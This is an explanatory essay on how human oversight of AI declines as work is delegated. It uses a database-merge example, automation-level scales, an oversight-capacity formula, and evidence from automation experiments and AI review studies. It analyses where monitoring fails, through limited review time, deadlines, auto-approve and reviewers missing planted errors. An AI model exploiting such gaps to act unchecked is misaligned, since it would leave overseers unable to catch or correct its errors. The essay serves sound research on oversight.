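# Does human oversight of AI decline gradually or suddenly as more work is delegated?

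## What would count as a gradual decline in oversight, and what as a sudden one?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when a risk calls for it. On this definition, oversight succeeds to the extent that harm becomes less likely and less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can read, observes that such rules presuppose reviewers with enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve.

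People's capacity to oversee an AI depends in part on how much of the work it does. Long before modern AI, operators in cockpits and control rooms sometimes failed to notice when a machine made mistakes on a task they had handed to it. It is less clear how oversight declines. It may decline a little with each increase in delegation, or people may be able to delegate a good deal with almost no loss of oversight and then, at some point, lose most of it at once. Telling the two apart requires a scale for delegation and a measure of the oversight that remains.

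### One database change, delegated three ways

Suppose a company's customer database contains thousands of duplicate records because people have signed up twice under different email addresses, and a data engineer has to merge them. The danger is that the engineer merges the records of two different people, such as a father and son with the same name and address, and one starts to receive the other's bills.

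With *suggestion*, the AI proposes and the engineer does the work. The AI might recommend treating two records as one person whenever the name and postcode match. The engineer decides whether that is a good rule, writes the script and runs it. She may still overlook the father and son who share both, but she has to think about the rule before it is applied to the database.

With *drafting*, the AI produces the work and she releases it. She receives a finished script and a list of 4,000 pairs to merge, and the database doesn't change until she approves. Her remaining job is to read what the AI produced, but she can approve the merge without reading every pair.

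With *execution*, the AI acts, and she watches or checks its work afterwards. It has its own access to the database and merges the records while she follows a log, or she looks at a sample the next morning. If the billing system ran overnight, some of the wrong letters are already in the post by then.

Researchers have graded such arrangements since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one, and the human still acts. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. Above level 7 the computer doesn't always report,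 and at level 10 it does so only if it decides to.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own scale from manual to automatic, so a system can be high on one and low on another. Wickens (2021), in a talk for NASA called *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, illustrates this with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. The aid can help assess the situation by displaying all nearby aircraft (a low level) or only the most threatening one (a high level). It can help decide what to do by offering a choice between climbing and turning left, or by commanding a climb and sometimes flying it. The *degree of automation* increases with higher levels and later stages.

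Suggestion corresponds roughly to levels 2 to 4, drafting to level 5, and execution to level 6 and above. In terms of stages, an AI that suggests does some of the analysis and proposes a choice, one that drafts makes most of the choices, and one that executes also carries them out. Experiments with older automation point to a possible boundary between analysing and choosing, which is one reason to consider the stages as well.

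*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar mapping for software work. It puts a "suggestive assistant" at levels 2 to 4, a "delegated executor" at 5 to 6, a "proactive actor" that also starts sub-tasks at 6 to 7, and an "autonomous orchestrator" at 8 to 10. The delegated executor covers two levels whose difference is important for oversight, because an inattentive person holds up the work at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

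The ten levels fit drafting worst, because they describe one decision at a time, and level 5 assumes that a person can survey an action before approving or rejecting it. The engineer approves 4,000 merges with one click, along with choices she may never hear about, such as which of two phone numbers to keep. She has moved only one level, from 4 to 5, but she has given up nearly every stage of the work except the final approval.

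AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves, can make more decisions between checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% run at most ten steps before intervention and 74% rely primarily on human evaluation. Even a limit of ten steps can mean only one check for every ten decisions.

Hasan and colleagues define autonomy as a function of task, context and collaboration pattern, so the same product can operate at different levels. An assistant might only draft changes to the live database but execute them in a test copy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities, and grades agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A user in the consultant role can comment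 on the work and pause the agent, but may have no way to take over or edit the result directly. The ten levels don't capture that restriction, which affects whether an error gets fixed once it is found.

Jamieson and Skraaning, writing about human-factors research, agree with a colleague's criticism that models of stages and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is safest to treat the three steps as coarse labels for who does what, with no fixed distance between them. The degree of automation is also only a partial ranking. For example, one aid shows the pilot only the worst threat and leaves the choice to them, while another shows every aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre. There is no agreed way to say which automates more.

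### Measuring the oversight that remains

*Oversight capacity* is the share of an AI system's errors that people find and correct before the errors do harm. It is the product of three factors:

oversight capacity = coverage × detection rate × share of found errors corrected in time

*Coverage* is the share of the AI's output that a person looks at. The *detection rate* is the share of errors in that output that the person finds. The last factor is the share of detected errors that are caught early enough for someone to block or undo the damage.

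Suppose the engineer looks at 90% of the proposed merges, spots 60% of the errors among them, and fixes 95% of the ones she spots before the billing run. She then stops about 51% of the errors (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.513). Out of 1,000 wrong merges, she never looks at 100, looks at 360 without noticing the error, and catches 27 too late. A manager who knew only that she reviews 90% of the merges would probably guess that she stops a much larger share of the errors.

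Each factor is a share of what passed the previous one, so the factors can be multiplied even if they are not independent. The multiplication does require errors to be spread evenly across the output. If the engineer opens the most suspicious pairs first, the half she opens may contain four-fifths of the errors, and coverage then has to mean the share of errors in the pairs she opened.

A reviewer can correct every error it looks up and still miss others because it checks too little of the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model, standing in for the human reviewer, checked drafts that contained wrong figures. All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it. All 16 errors that escaped were in reviews that never looked at such a line, so better skill at spotting errors would not have caught them. People may well behave differently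 from this model, whose prompt spelled out the costs of checking, but its overall catch rate alone would not have shown that the problem was coverage rather than detection. The accuracy of the AI under review is also a poor guide to how much of its work needs checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems 0.3 points apart in accuracy, which needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same 76% reliability.

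Finding an error and fixing it are likewise separate tasks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates mistakes in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, with the roles reversed, so that the AI flags errors and people correct them. Each succeeds 80% of the time, so together they fix 64% of the detectable errors. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces that share to 48%, and with AI-only review 17 jurisdictions reach the error target in either case. When ordinary human review is added, 25 jurisdictions reach the target with weaker flagging and 24 with weaker correction, because flagged cases skip the ordinary review and a failed correction is not checked again.

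Time may be the tightest constraint on overseeing agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. Restoring a backup can undo a bad merge, for example, but it can't recall a letter that has already been posted.

All three factors are measurable in principle. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models build, defend and test, proposes similar indicators: the catch rate on *planted errors* (mistakes inserted on purpose), the median review time compared with the time available for the decision, and the time needed to halt the system compared with the time before consequences occur. The formula leaves out severity. It counts a misaddressed newsletter and a misaddressed medical bill as one error each, whereas Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by the harm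 it prevents.

### Five shapes of decline

Delegation here runs from 0, where the engineer makes every merge herself, to 100, where the AI makes them all without asking. The figures below are invented and show oversight capacity as a percentage.

| Delegation | 0 | 20 | 40 | 49 | 51 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 50 | 42 | 34 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 18 | 10 |
| Steep but continuous decline | 50 | 49 | 42 | 31 | 29 | 18 | 11 | 10 |
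| Kink | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 42 | 26 | 10 |
| Jump | 50 | 49 | 42 | 40 | 20 | 18 | 11 | 10 |
| After a jump that does not reverse, as delegation falls again | 30 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 11 | 10 |

All of them end at 10%, so a gradual decline can still be large. The steep curve and the jump have the same values at every round number and differ only at 49 and 51, which suggests they would be hard to tell apart in real data.

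Several mild declines that happen together can look like one severe decline. If each of the three factors in the engineer's case loses a tenth of its value, oversight capacity falls from 51% to 37%, a loss of more than a quarter.

A kink is a point where the slope changes but the value does not jump. Limited reviewing time produces one. Naito writes *V* for the number of outputs in a period, *L* for the reviewer time each one needs and *C* for the time available. Proper review of everything is possible only while *V* × *L* ≤ *C*; beyond that, the coverage ratio *C*/(*VL*) drops below one. If the engineer has 30 hours a week and each change takes 15 minutes, she can review 120 changes a week. At 150 her coverage is 80%, and at 240 it is 50%. With detection and correction still at 0.6 and 0.95, her oversight capacity stays at 57% up to 120 changes a week and falls to half that by 240. If one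 change in twenty contains an error, this doubling of volume more than triples the errors that slip past her, from about 2.6 a week to 8.6.

Naito calls this constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the bend could be less sharp with real reviewers. They may begin to hurry well before the limit. Past it, they may skim everything instead of skipping some of it, in which case coverage looks perfect but the detection rate falls.

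A sudden decline requires something all-or-nothing, such as a deadline. Suppose the billing run starts at midnight, and the engineer applies all her corrections at once after reading the whole batch. A few more merges push her finishing time from 11:50 p.m. to 12:10 a.m. Coverage and detection are unchanged, but the share corrected in time falls from 95% to perhaps 10%, and oversight capacity falls from 51% to 5%. A setting can have a similar effect. One click turns on *auto-approve*, which lets an agent act without asking permission for each action. Whether this is a small increase in delegation is debatable, because it raises the level of delegation by only one or two steps but possibly affects thousands of actions.

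The vocabulary for the last shape comes from ecology, where a lake can turn from clear to murky and stay murky after the pollution has eased. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) describe a range of responses to changing conditions, from smooth to discontinuous, and trace alternative stable states to positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. A similar loop is plausible in oversight. Naito notes that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. If the detection rate falls from 60% to 30%, people see 30 of every 100 errors instead of 60, so the AI appears to have improved when checking has got worse, which invites even less checking. Lost skill also weakens oversight. Wickens lists it among the reasons people cope badly when automation fails, and gives the example of pilots who have rarely flown by hand.

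*Ecological Thresholds* (2006) defines a threshold as a point of abrupt change, or one where small changes in a driver may produce large responses. For oversight, a *threshold* is a point where a small increase in delegation produces a disproportionately large loss of oversight capacity. A jump meets that definition, and so does a sufficiently steep stretch of a continuous curve. A kink, where the slope changes abruptly, does not meet it on its own because the bend itself involves no loss.

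Walker and Meyers (2004), who compiled a database of ecological thresholds, insist on separating systems that have alternative stable states from systems that do not, because the difference can have profound consequences for management. It can matter just as much to a manager who delegates work to an AI. Cautious managers usually start small and watch what happens. This works well on the steady line, where delegating the first 20% of the work lowers oversight by eight points and delegating the next 20% lowers it by another eight. On the steep curve, delegating the first 20% lowers oversight by only one point. A straight-line forecast from that result would put oversight at 45% under full delegation, but the figure in the table is 10%.

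With a kink, it is useful to know where reviewing time runs out. Hiring delays that point but does not remove it; by Naito's arithmetic, if the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years. With a jump, small steps offer no protection on the step that crosses it, so the backup or the delayed billing run has to be in place beforehand. If the loss does not reverse, going back later is a poor fallback. The company in the table that returns every merge to its engineer gets 30% where it once had 50%. It has a better chance if it keeps her in practice while the AI is still doing the work, which is why *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes scheduled unaided practice among its conditions for competent review.

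## How can data separate a gradual decline from a sudden one?

A manager choosing between these precautions has to know whether oversight declines gradually or suddenly, and she can easily misread her own company's figures. The same reviewers' oversight can seem to decline either way, depending on how she measures delegation, whether she averages over people and how she scores success.

### Ranks have no distances between them

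Suppose the company measures oversight capacity under four settings for its database agent, each giving the agent more freedom than the last. The figures are invented.

| Setting | Minutes unattended | Actions per approval | Oversight capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 10 | 20 | 46% |
| C | 70 | 40 | 22% |
| D | 80 | 400 | 18% |

If the manager plots oversight by rank, with A to D equally spaced, she sees a sudden drop between B and C, where oversight falls by 24 points, compared with 4 points from A to B and 4 from C to D. If she plots it against minutes unattended, she sees a straight line that falls by 0.4 points a minute. If she plots it against actions per approval, the sudden drop reappears, because oversight falls by 24 points over the 20 extra actions between B and C but by only 4 points over the 360 extra actions between C and D.

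The degree of automation ranks levels of delegation without measuring the distances between them, so "linear" and "abrupt" have no fixed meaning on that scale. Rank correlations also ignore the size of each change. The series 50, 49, 48, 10 and 50, 37, 23, 10 both fall at every step, so both have a perfect rank correlation of −1 with delegation. A true jump would remain under any continuous stretching of the axis, because stretching can't close a gap in a curve. But four measurements are too few to show whether there is a gap.

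The remedy is to measure delegation in real units, such as minutes unattended, actions per approval, or lines per review, which charts of defect density in code review already use. These measures can give very different results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes but made only two changes outside itself: it renamed a user account and sent a message to the wrong person. That is a long stretch without supervision when measured in actions, but a very short one when measured in changes that someone might have to undo.

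The length of a run also depends partly on how badly it goes. According to the same paper, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A plot of oversight against the number of actions an agent took therefore partly reflects the agent's errors. It is safer to set the level of delegation in advance, for example by making the agent stop for approval after every 20 actions.

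### A smooth average can hide individual jumps

A group's average coverage can fall in nearly a straight line even when every reviewer goes from full checking to none in a single step. Suppose ten reviewers each read an agent's entire log until the number of actions per approval passes a personal limit, and then stop reading. Their limits are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. At 10 actions per approval, nine of them are still reading, so average coverage is 90%. It falls to 50% at 50 actions and 10% at 90.

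Psychologists have warned about this problem with group averages since the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people learn to sort things by a rule, cites an early warning by the psychologist Estes that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, for example, the average learning curve looks continuous, but each mouse improved rather quickly and at a different time from the others.

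Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026), in *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models*, work out the mathematics for HIV patients, whose viral load falls fast at the start of treatment and then levels off. Each patient's rate of decline changes around a personal changepoint. In the simplest version of their model, the width of the change in the group average is

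*w* = √(σ² + 1/κ²)

where σ is the spread of the changepoints across people and 1/κ measures how gradual the change is within one person. The same formula holds for reviewers whose coverage falls from full to none, if their switching points follow a normal distribution. Suppose one group of reviewers all stop abruptly, at points with a spread of 30 actions per approval. In another group everyone slows down around the same point, but gradually, with 1/κ equal to 30. Both groups have a *w* of 30, and their average curves are identical.

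The spread of results at a single level of delegation gives some information the average hides. Average coverage of 50% could mean that half the reviewers read everything and half read nothing, or that everyone reads half. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a split like the first case in AI models. They trained small models from hundreds of random starting points to add long numbers, and at many model sizes the results fell into a high cluster and a low one. As the models grew, the most common score jumped while the mean rose more smoothly. They also confirmed two clusters among 80 partly reset copies of a language model, using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest single-peaked distribution.

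A researcher could apply the same test to reviewers, but two clusters would not prove that anyone had switched. Half the reviewers might always have read everything, and the other half might never have done so. To rule that out, the researcher has to follow the same people across several levels of delegation. Aligning everyone's curves at their largest drops before averaging them makes random noise look like a sudden decline, because every noisy curve has a largest drop.

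### All-or-nothing scores make a cliff out of a slope

Suppose an engineer reviews an agent's work that contains 20 errors, and the review counts as a success only if she catches all of them. If she catches each error with probability 0.99, she succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 0.95 her success rate is 36%, and at 0.90 it is 12%. The average number of errors she misses rises much more evenly, from 0.2 to 1 to 2.

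The success rate falls fastest at first, dropping 18 points when the detection rate goes from 1.00 to 0.99 but only 3 points when it goes from 0.91 to 0.90. The calculation assumes her misses are independent. If they cluster because she was tired on some days and alert on others, she will get through more batches without a miss. In the extreme case where she catches either everything or nothing in each batch, a detection rate of 0.90 gives a success rate of 90%, not 12%.

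Whether this cliff matters depends on how much harm a missed error causes. If one missed error can expose the whole customer database, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure, and the company faces a steep loss of safety. If each wrong merge affects only one or two customers, the number of missed errors is a better measure. Oversight capacity is the share of errors that reviewers catch, so a steep fall in the all-or-nothing score is weak evidence about whether that capacity declines gradually or suddenly.

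A pass mark can similarly make a gradual change look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows how a cut-off can make smooth progress in an underlying score look like a jump. If the company passes reviewers who catch at least 80% of the errors in a long test, nearly everyone with a true detection rate of 85% will pass and nearly everyone at 75% will fail. The text recommends replacing pass/fail scores with continuous ones where possible.

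Continuous scores don't remove every jump, though. AI researchers have argued for years over whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models are products of the scoring. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey that dispute in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and conclude that continuous measures smooth out some of the jumps but not others. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of models after replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error. A jump in oversight that appears in a pass rate is suspect unless it also appears in the share of errors caught.

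### Two or three conditions leave the shape open

An experiment with two conditions, such as low and high automation, can show that oversight fell, but not whether it fell gradually or suddenly. Adding a third condition helps little. Suppose oversight capacity is 50% with no delegation, 30% at the halfway point and 10% at full delegation. A straight line fits these results, but so do two sudden 20-point drops, one a quarter of the way along and the other at three quarters. If the middle figure is 48% instead, nearly all the loss comes in the second half, but it could be a sudden drop anywhere in that half or a steady decline across it.

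Sampling error alone could also produce a sizeable drop between two conditions. If reviewers catch half of 20 errors in one condition, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. To reduce it to 5 points, a researcher needs about 385 errors per condition, which would take 7,700 changes at a rate of one error in every twenty changes.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, get closer to a full curve by turning the problem round. Their framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), starts from the reliability that an organisation wants and works out how much human review it needs to get there. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. READY accepts verdicts at or above a confidence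 cut-off and sends the rest to a person, so that

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The cut-offs were chosen on half of the cases and tested on the other half. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 differed in accuracy by 0.3 points, but to reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so a less strict cut-off met the target and let more of its work skip review.

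Chatrath and colleagues repeated the calculation for 31 reliability targets, enough to draw a curve, and some of the curves contain large steps. When the target rises from 71% to 76%, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's work that needs review goes from 33.6% to 100%. This step occurs because the system gave only five different confidence values across all the cases, which left very few places to put the cut-off. A coarse measure can therefore create a jump by itself, even when many conditions are tested.

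READY can't show whether people check less well as they delegate more, because no reviewers took part. Its calculation assumes that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive, regardless of the number. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 depends heavily on this figure. If reviewers resolve only 80%, then 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases need review, compared with 41.6% of Sonnet 5's, a gap of about 27 points. If they resolve every case, the figures are 27.2% and 25.6%, a gap of 1.6 points. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate may change with the cut-off, since a stricter selection can leave reviewers with harder cases, and they call for future studies to measure it.

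### A study that could tell the shapes apart

To measure the detection rate, researchers would have to plant errors, because they need to know where all the errors are. The errors have to be equally hard to detect at every level of delegation. Otherwise, detection would drop if an agent made subtler mistakes on longer runs, even if the reviewers were as careful as before. Researchers can test the difficulty on a separate group first, then rotate the errors so that each one appears equally often at each level. They should also log which items a reviewer opens and when each correction takes effect. With those records, they can tell whether oversight capacity fell because of lower coverage, lower detection or later corrections.

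The study also needs many levels of delegation on a numerical scale, perhaps ten settings between 1 and 400 actions per approval. If oversight drops suddenly between the settings of 20 and 50 actions, the drop could be anywhere in that interval, so a second round should test more levels where the first round found the steepest fall.

Each person has to work at every level, which takes a long time. With ten levels, 20 planted errors per level and one error in every twenty items, each reviewer checks 4,000 items, or about 22 hours of work at 20 seconds an item. Planting errors more densely would shorten the study, but reviewers who keep finding errors may stay more alert than they would in their real jobs. Coverage takes less work to study because a log of opened items provides a data point for every item, whether or not it contains an error.

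Researchers can measure each person repeatedly and test whether a smooth curve or a broken line better predicts the results. Burger and colleagues did this with 46 HIV patients, who had a median of eight measurements each. They used each model to predict each measurement from the remaining data, including the same patient's other results. The smooth model predicted better, by 21.1 points on a logarithmic scale (standard error 7.0). Both models produced a smooth average for the group, so the average alone could not have distinguished them. A study of people reviewing AI work should also test a model with a jump in level, because the broken line in the HIV study changes only in slope.

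Which model fits better may matter less than the estimated width of the transition. A smooth curve can be as steep as the data require, and the abrupt model is its limiting case. In the HIV model, the change within one person goes from 10% to 90% complete over a distance of 2.56/κ. A reviewer whose checking collapses between 19 and 21 actions per approval has a threshold for practical purposes, even if a smooth curve fits her data best, while a reviewer whose checking fades between 20 and 80 does not.

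Finally, the researchers should lower delegation through the same levels. Suppose a reviewer reads 80% of the log at 40 actions per approval while delegation is rising, but only 50% at the same level while it is falling. She may have formed a habit of not checking that persists after delegation falls, or she may just be tired or slow to adjust. A comparison group that stays at one level throughout would reveal the effect of fatigue, and longer periods at each level would give slow adjusters time to catch up. If the gap remains after both precautions, it is good evidence that lowering delegation does not restore the lost oversight.

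## Does human performance drop sharply once machines choose the action?

Older research suggests one well-known possible threshold, between machines that analyse a situation and machines that also choose what to do about it. The idea grew out of work on the "lumberjack effect", the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves results while the machine works but worsens them when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends their 2014 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments), which tested this hypothesis.

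### Eighteen experiments in ranks

The meta-analysis covers 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by result, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. If the difference between two results was not statistically significant, they counted it as a tie. Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares the conditions in pairs. In the form that allows for ties, it is

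τ = (C − D) / √(A × B)

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the higher score and D the number in which it had the lower one. A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and B the number that differ in score. A τ of +1 means that every increase in automation raised the score, and −1 that every increase lowered it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
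| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −.24 |

*Return-to-manual performance* is how well people do a task by hand after the automation fails completely. The engineer with the duplicate customer records would face this test if the AI tool went down and she had to write the merge script herself. Noticing that the tool has merged a father's record with his son's is a different test.

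Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing. Some of the experiments measured it by questioning people, and others inferred it from mistakes such as following wrong advice. The meta-analysis therefore includes undetected errors, but combines them with other measures. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

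### Two experiments behind the boundary

The analysts then looked separately at six experiments in which the degree of automation crossed from analysing information to choosing actions. In these, the degree of automation correlated on average +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with return-to-manual performance, compared with −.34 across all nine experiments that measured return-to-manual performance. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to a failure once the automation takes over some or all of the choice of action.

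Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. One, from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), has a τ of −.816. The other, a 2011 experiment on sleep loss from the same Berlin laboratory, has a τ of −1. Their average, −.908, matches the published −.90 apart from rounding.

The other four experiments can't have contributed. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reprints the results for two of them, by Cummings and Mitchell and by Sarter and Schroeder, and the return-to-manual column is empty for both. The other two, by Crocoll and Coury and by Rovira and colleagues, have no value in the meta-analysis that would keep the average near −.90. The overall figure of −.34 is also consistent with this reading.

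Without the two Berlin experiments, the other seven average only −.17, but this is weaker support for a special boundary than it first appears. One of the seven, by Endsley and Kiris (1995), has a τ of −.84, slightly stronger than the figure for Manzey and colleagues, even though the analysts did not count it as crossing the boundary.

### Choosing an action or carrying it out

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an alarm sounded. The students had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair, and keep the oxygen and pressure steady by hand during the 60-second repair.

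One group of 14 worked without help throughout. The other three groups each had a different aid:

- The first aid diagnosed the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The second also listed the actions to take, which the student then carried out.
- The third also carried out the actions itself, once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan.

The session had five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three groups used their aids in between. While the aids worked, students ordered the correct repair after an average of 20.9 seconds with the third aid, compared with 28.3 seconds with the first and 28.5 with the second. Students using the third aid also kept the oxygen within its target range for longer.

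After the researchers withdrew the aids, students in all three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as before and somewhat faster. The loss appeared only in how long the oxygen stayed out of range. On that measure, students who had used the first or second aid had improved considerably since the opening block, while those who had used the third did slightly worse than at the start. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers compared the first two groups combined with the third, but they call the evidence for an effect "weak".

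The proposed boundary lies between the first aid, which did not choose actions, and the second, which did. Manzey and colleagues found no loss in human performance between these two. They found a loss between the second aid and the third, which also carried out the actions it chose.

The rank correlation can't show where the loss occurs. Of the three pairs of aids, one is a tie and the other two show a worse result with more automation, so τ = −2/√(3 × 2) = −.816. If the loss had come one step earlier, with the second and third aids equally bad, there would still be one tie and two worse results, so τ would be the same.

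The sleep-loss experiment can't locate the boundary either, because it left out the middle aid. Its 32 students used either the aid that only diagnosed or the one that also acted once they confirmed. With only two conditions, any significant difference, however small, gives a τ of exactly +1 or −1.

Each student in that experiment worked one session by day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Returning to manual work was considerably harder at night than by day with the aid that acted, but no harder with the diagnosis-only aid. The evidence for this pattern was borderline, with p = .05 for the time taken to identify faults and p < .09 for the time the oxygen spent out of range. The −1 therefore reflects a difference that appeared mainly in people who had missed a night's sleep.

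The two experiments are modest evidence that people recover less well from a breakdown if the machine has been carrying out the work. They do not show a sharp drop when the machine starts to choose the action. In the engineer's case, the second aid corresponds to suggestion and the third to drafting, because the third acted only after approval. Neither experiment included an aid that acted without approval.

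### Memory or practice?

The explanation given in the meta-analysis for this boundary is the "generation effect", the finding that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they were given. Operators who choose each action develop a better understanding of the system's state than those who only receive the choices, so they can take over more easily when the automation stops.

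The results of Manzey and colleagues fit a simpler explanation at least as well, that performance depends mainly on which parts of the job a person keeps doing. Students with the second aid did not have to work out what to do, but they still did it by hand, and their manual control improved. Students with the third aid got no such practice during the middle three blocks, and their manual control did not improve. Two hours with an aid is a short time in which to lose a skill, so the experiment probably shows people failing to learn rather than forgetting.

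Endsley and Kiris had found a similar result with a planning task. According to Manzey and colleagues, people took longer to decide when they had to go back to working without a decision aid. The loss was greatest among those who had used a "consensual AI expert system", which resembled the third Berlin aid. Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation, which bring some of the benefits and still keep the person involved. In a later experiment on controlling a changing process, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people had trouble returning to manual work, particularly after using aids that helped carry out actions.

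The meta-analysis supports only part of this advice. It recommends that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern, but it casts doubt on the idea that any intermediate level is best in general. Before turning to the data, it sketches a curve on which the harm from automation stays flat up to a high degree of automation and then rises, so that designers could automate up to the bend without added harm. Its conclusion rejects this curve because each added step seems to carry some risk, even at low degrees of automation.

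That would make the decline gradual, with a steeper stretch around the boundary. But the same analysts acknowledge that their ranks can't show how linear the relation is. The ranks also can't establish that every step lowers performance, because the method counts small losses as ties. In the first Berlin experiment, for example, the step from diagnosing to recommending produced no measurable loss.

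### Following a wrong diagnosis

How well people recover after a machine breaks down is weak evidence of how well they can oversee it, because oversight depends on noticing errors while the machine is still running. Manzey and colleagues also tested whether students noticed such errors. They warned the students that the aids were not perfectly reliable and told them to check every diagnosis. At the end of the fourth block, after a run of correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one.

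| Condition | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Aid that diagnosed | 6 of 14 |
| Aid that also recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Aid that also carried them out | 5 of 14 |

The test showed no sign of a boundary, but with one planted error and 14 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points between two aids.

The difference was larger between students with and without an aid. Of those without one, 13 out of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, compared with 24 out of 42 of those with one. If accuracy dropped sharply anywhere in this experiment, it dropped once the machine offered a diagnosis, before it chose an action.

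Low coverage explains only some of these misses. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a log of opened readings would have shown full coverage. Manzey and colleagues compare their behavior to looking without seeing. These 11 students spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

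In the sleep-loss experiment, 7 of the 16 students given a wrong diagnosis during the day accepted it, but only 1 of the 16 given one at night did. The type of aid again made no difference. The tired students checked more, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% during the day, perhaps because they knew they were likely to make mistakes. At night, people were better at catching the machine's error but those with the more automated aid were worse at taking over from it, so detection and recovery can evidently change in opposite directions.

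Two experiments give better evidence that it matters whether the machine chooses the action, though neither measured the return to manual work. In a study summarised by Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave airline pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice in flight. One aid reported whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane. The other also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, but the harm was greater when the aid recommended a response. The pilots tended to follow the wrong recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

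Rovira and colleagues (2007) found much the same in a simulated military command task. They compared an aid that organised information with three that supported the decision itself, and wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid named a single best option. A likely reason is that a person given a wrong diagnosis still has to work out a response and may notice the mistake while doing so, whereas a wrong recommendation removes that opportunity. Of all the evidence for the boundary, these two experiments bear most directly on oversight, but they show only that errors did more damage once the machine recommended an action. Researchers would need to test a finer series of aids to establish whether the damage jumps at that point or grows steadily.

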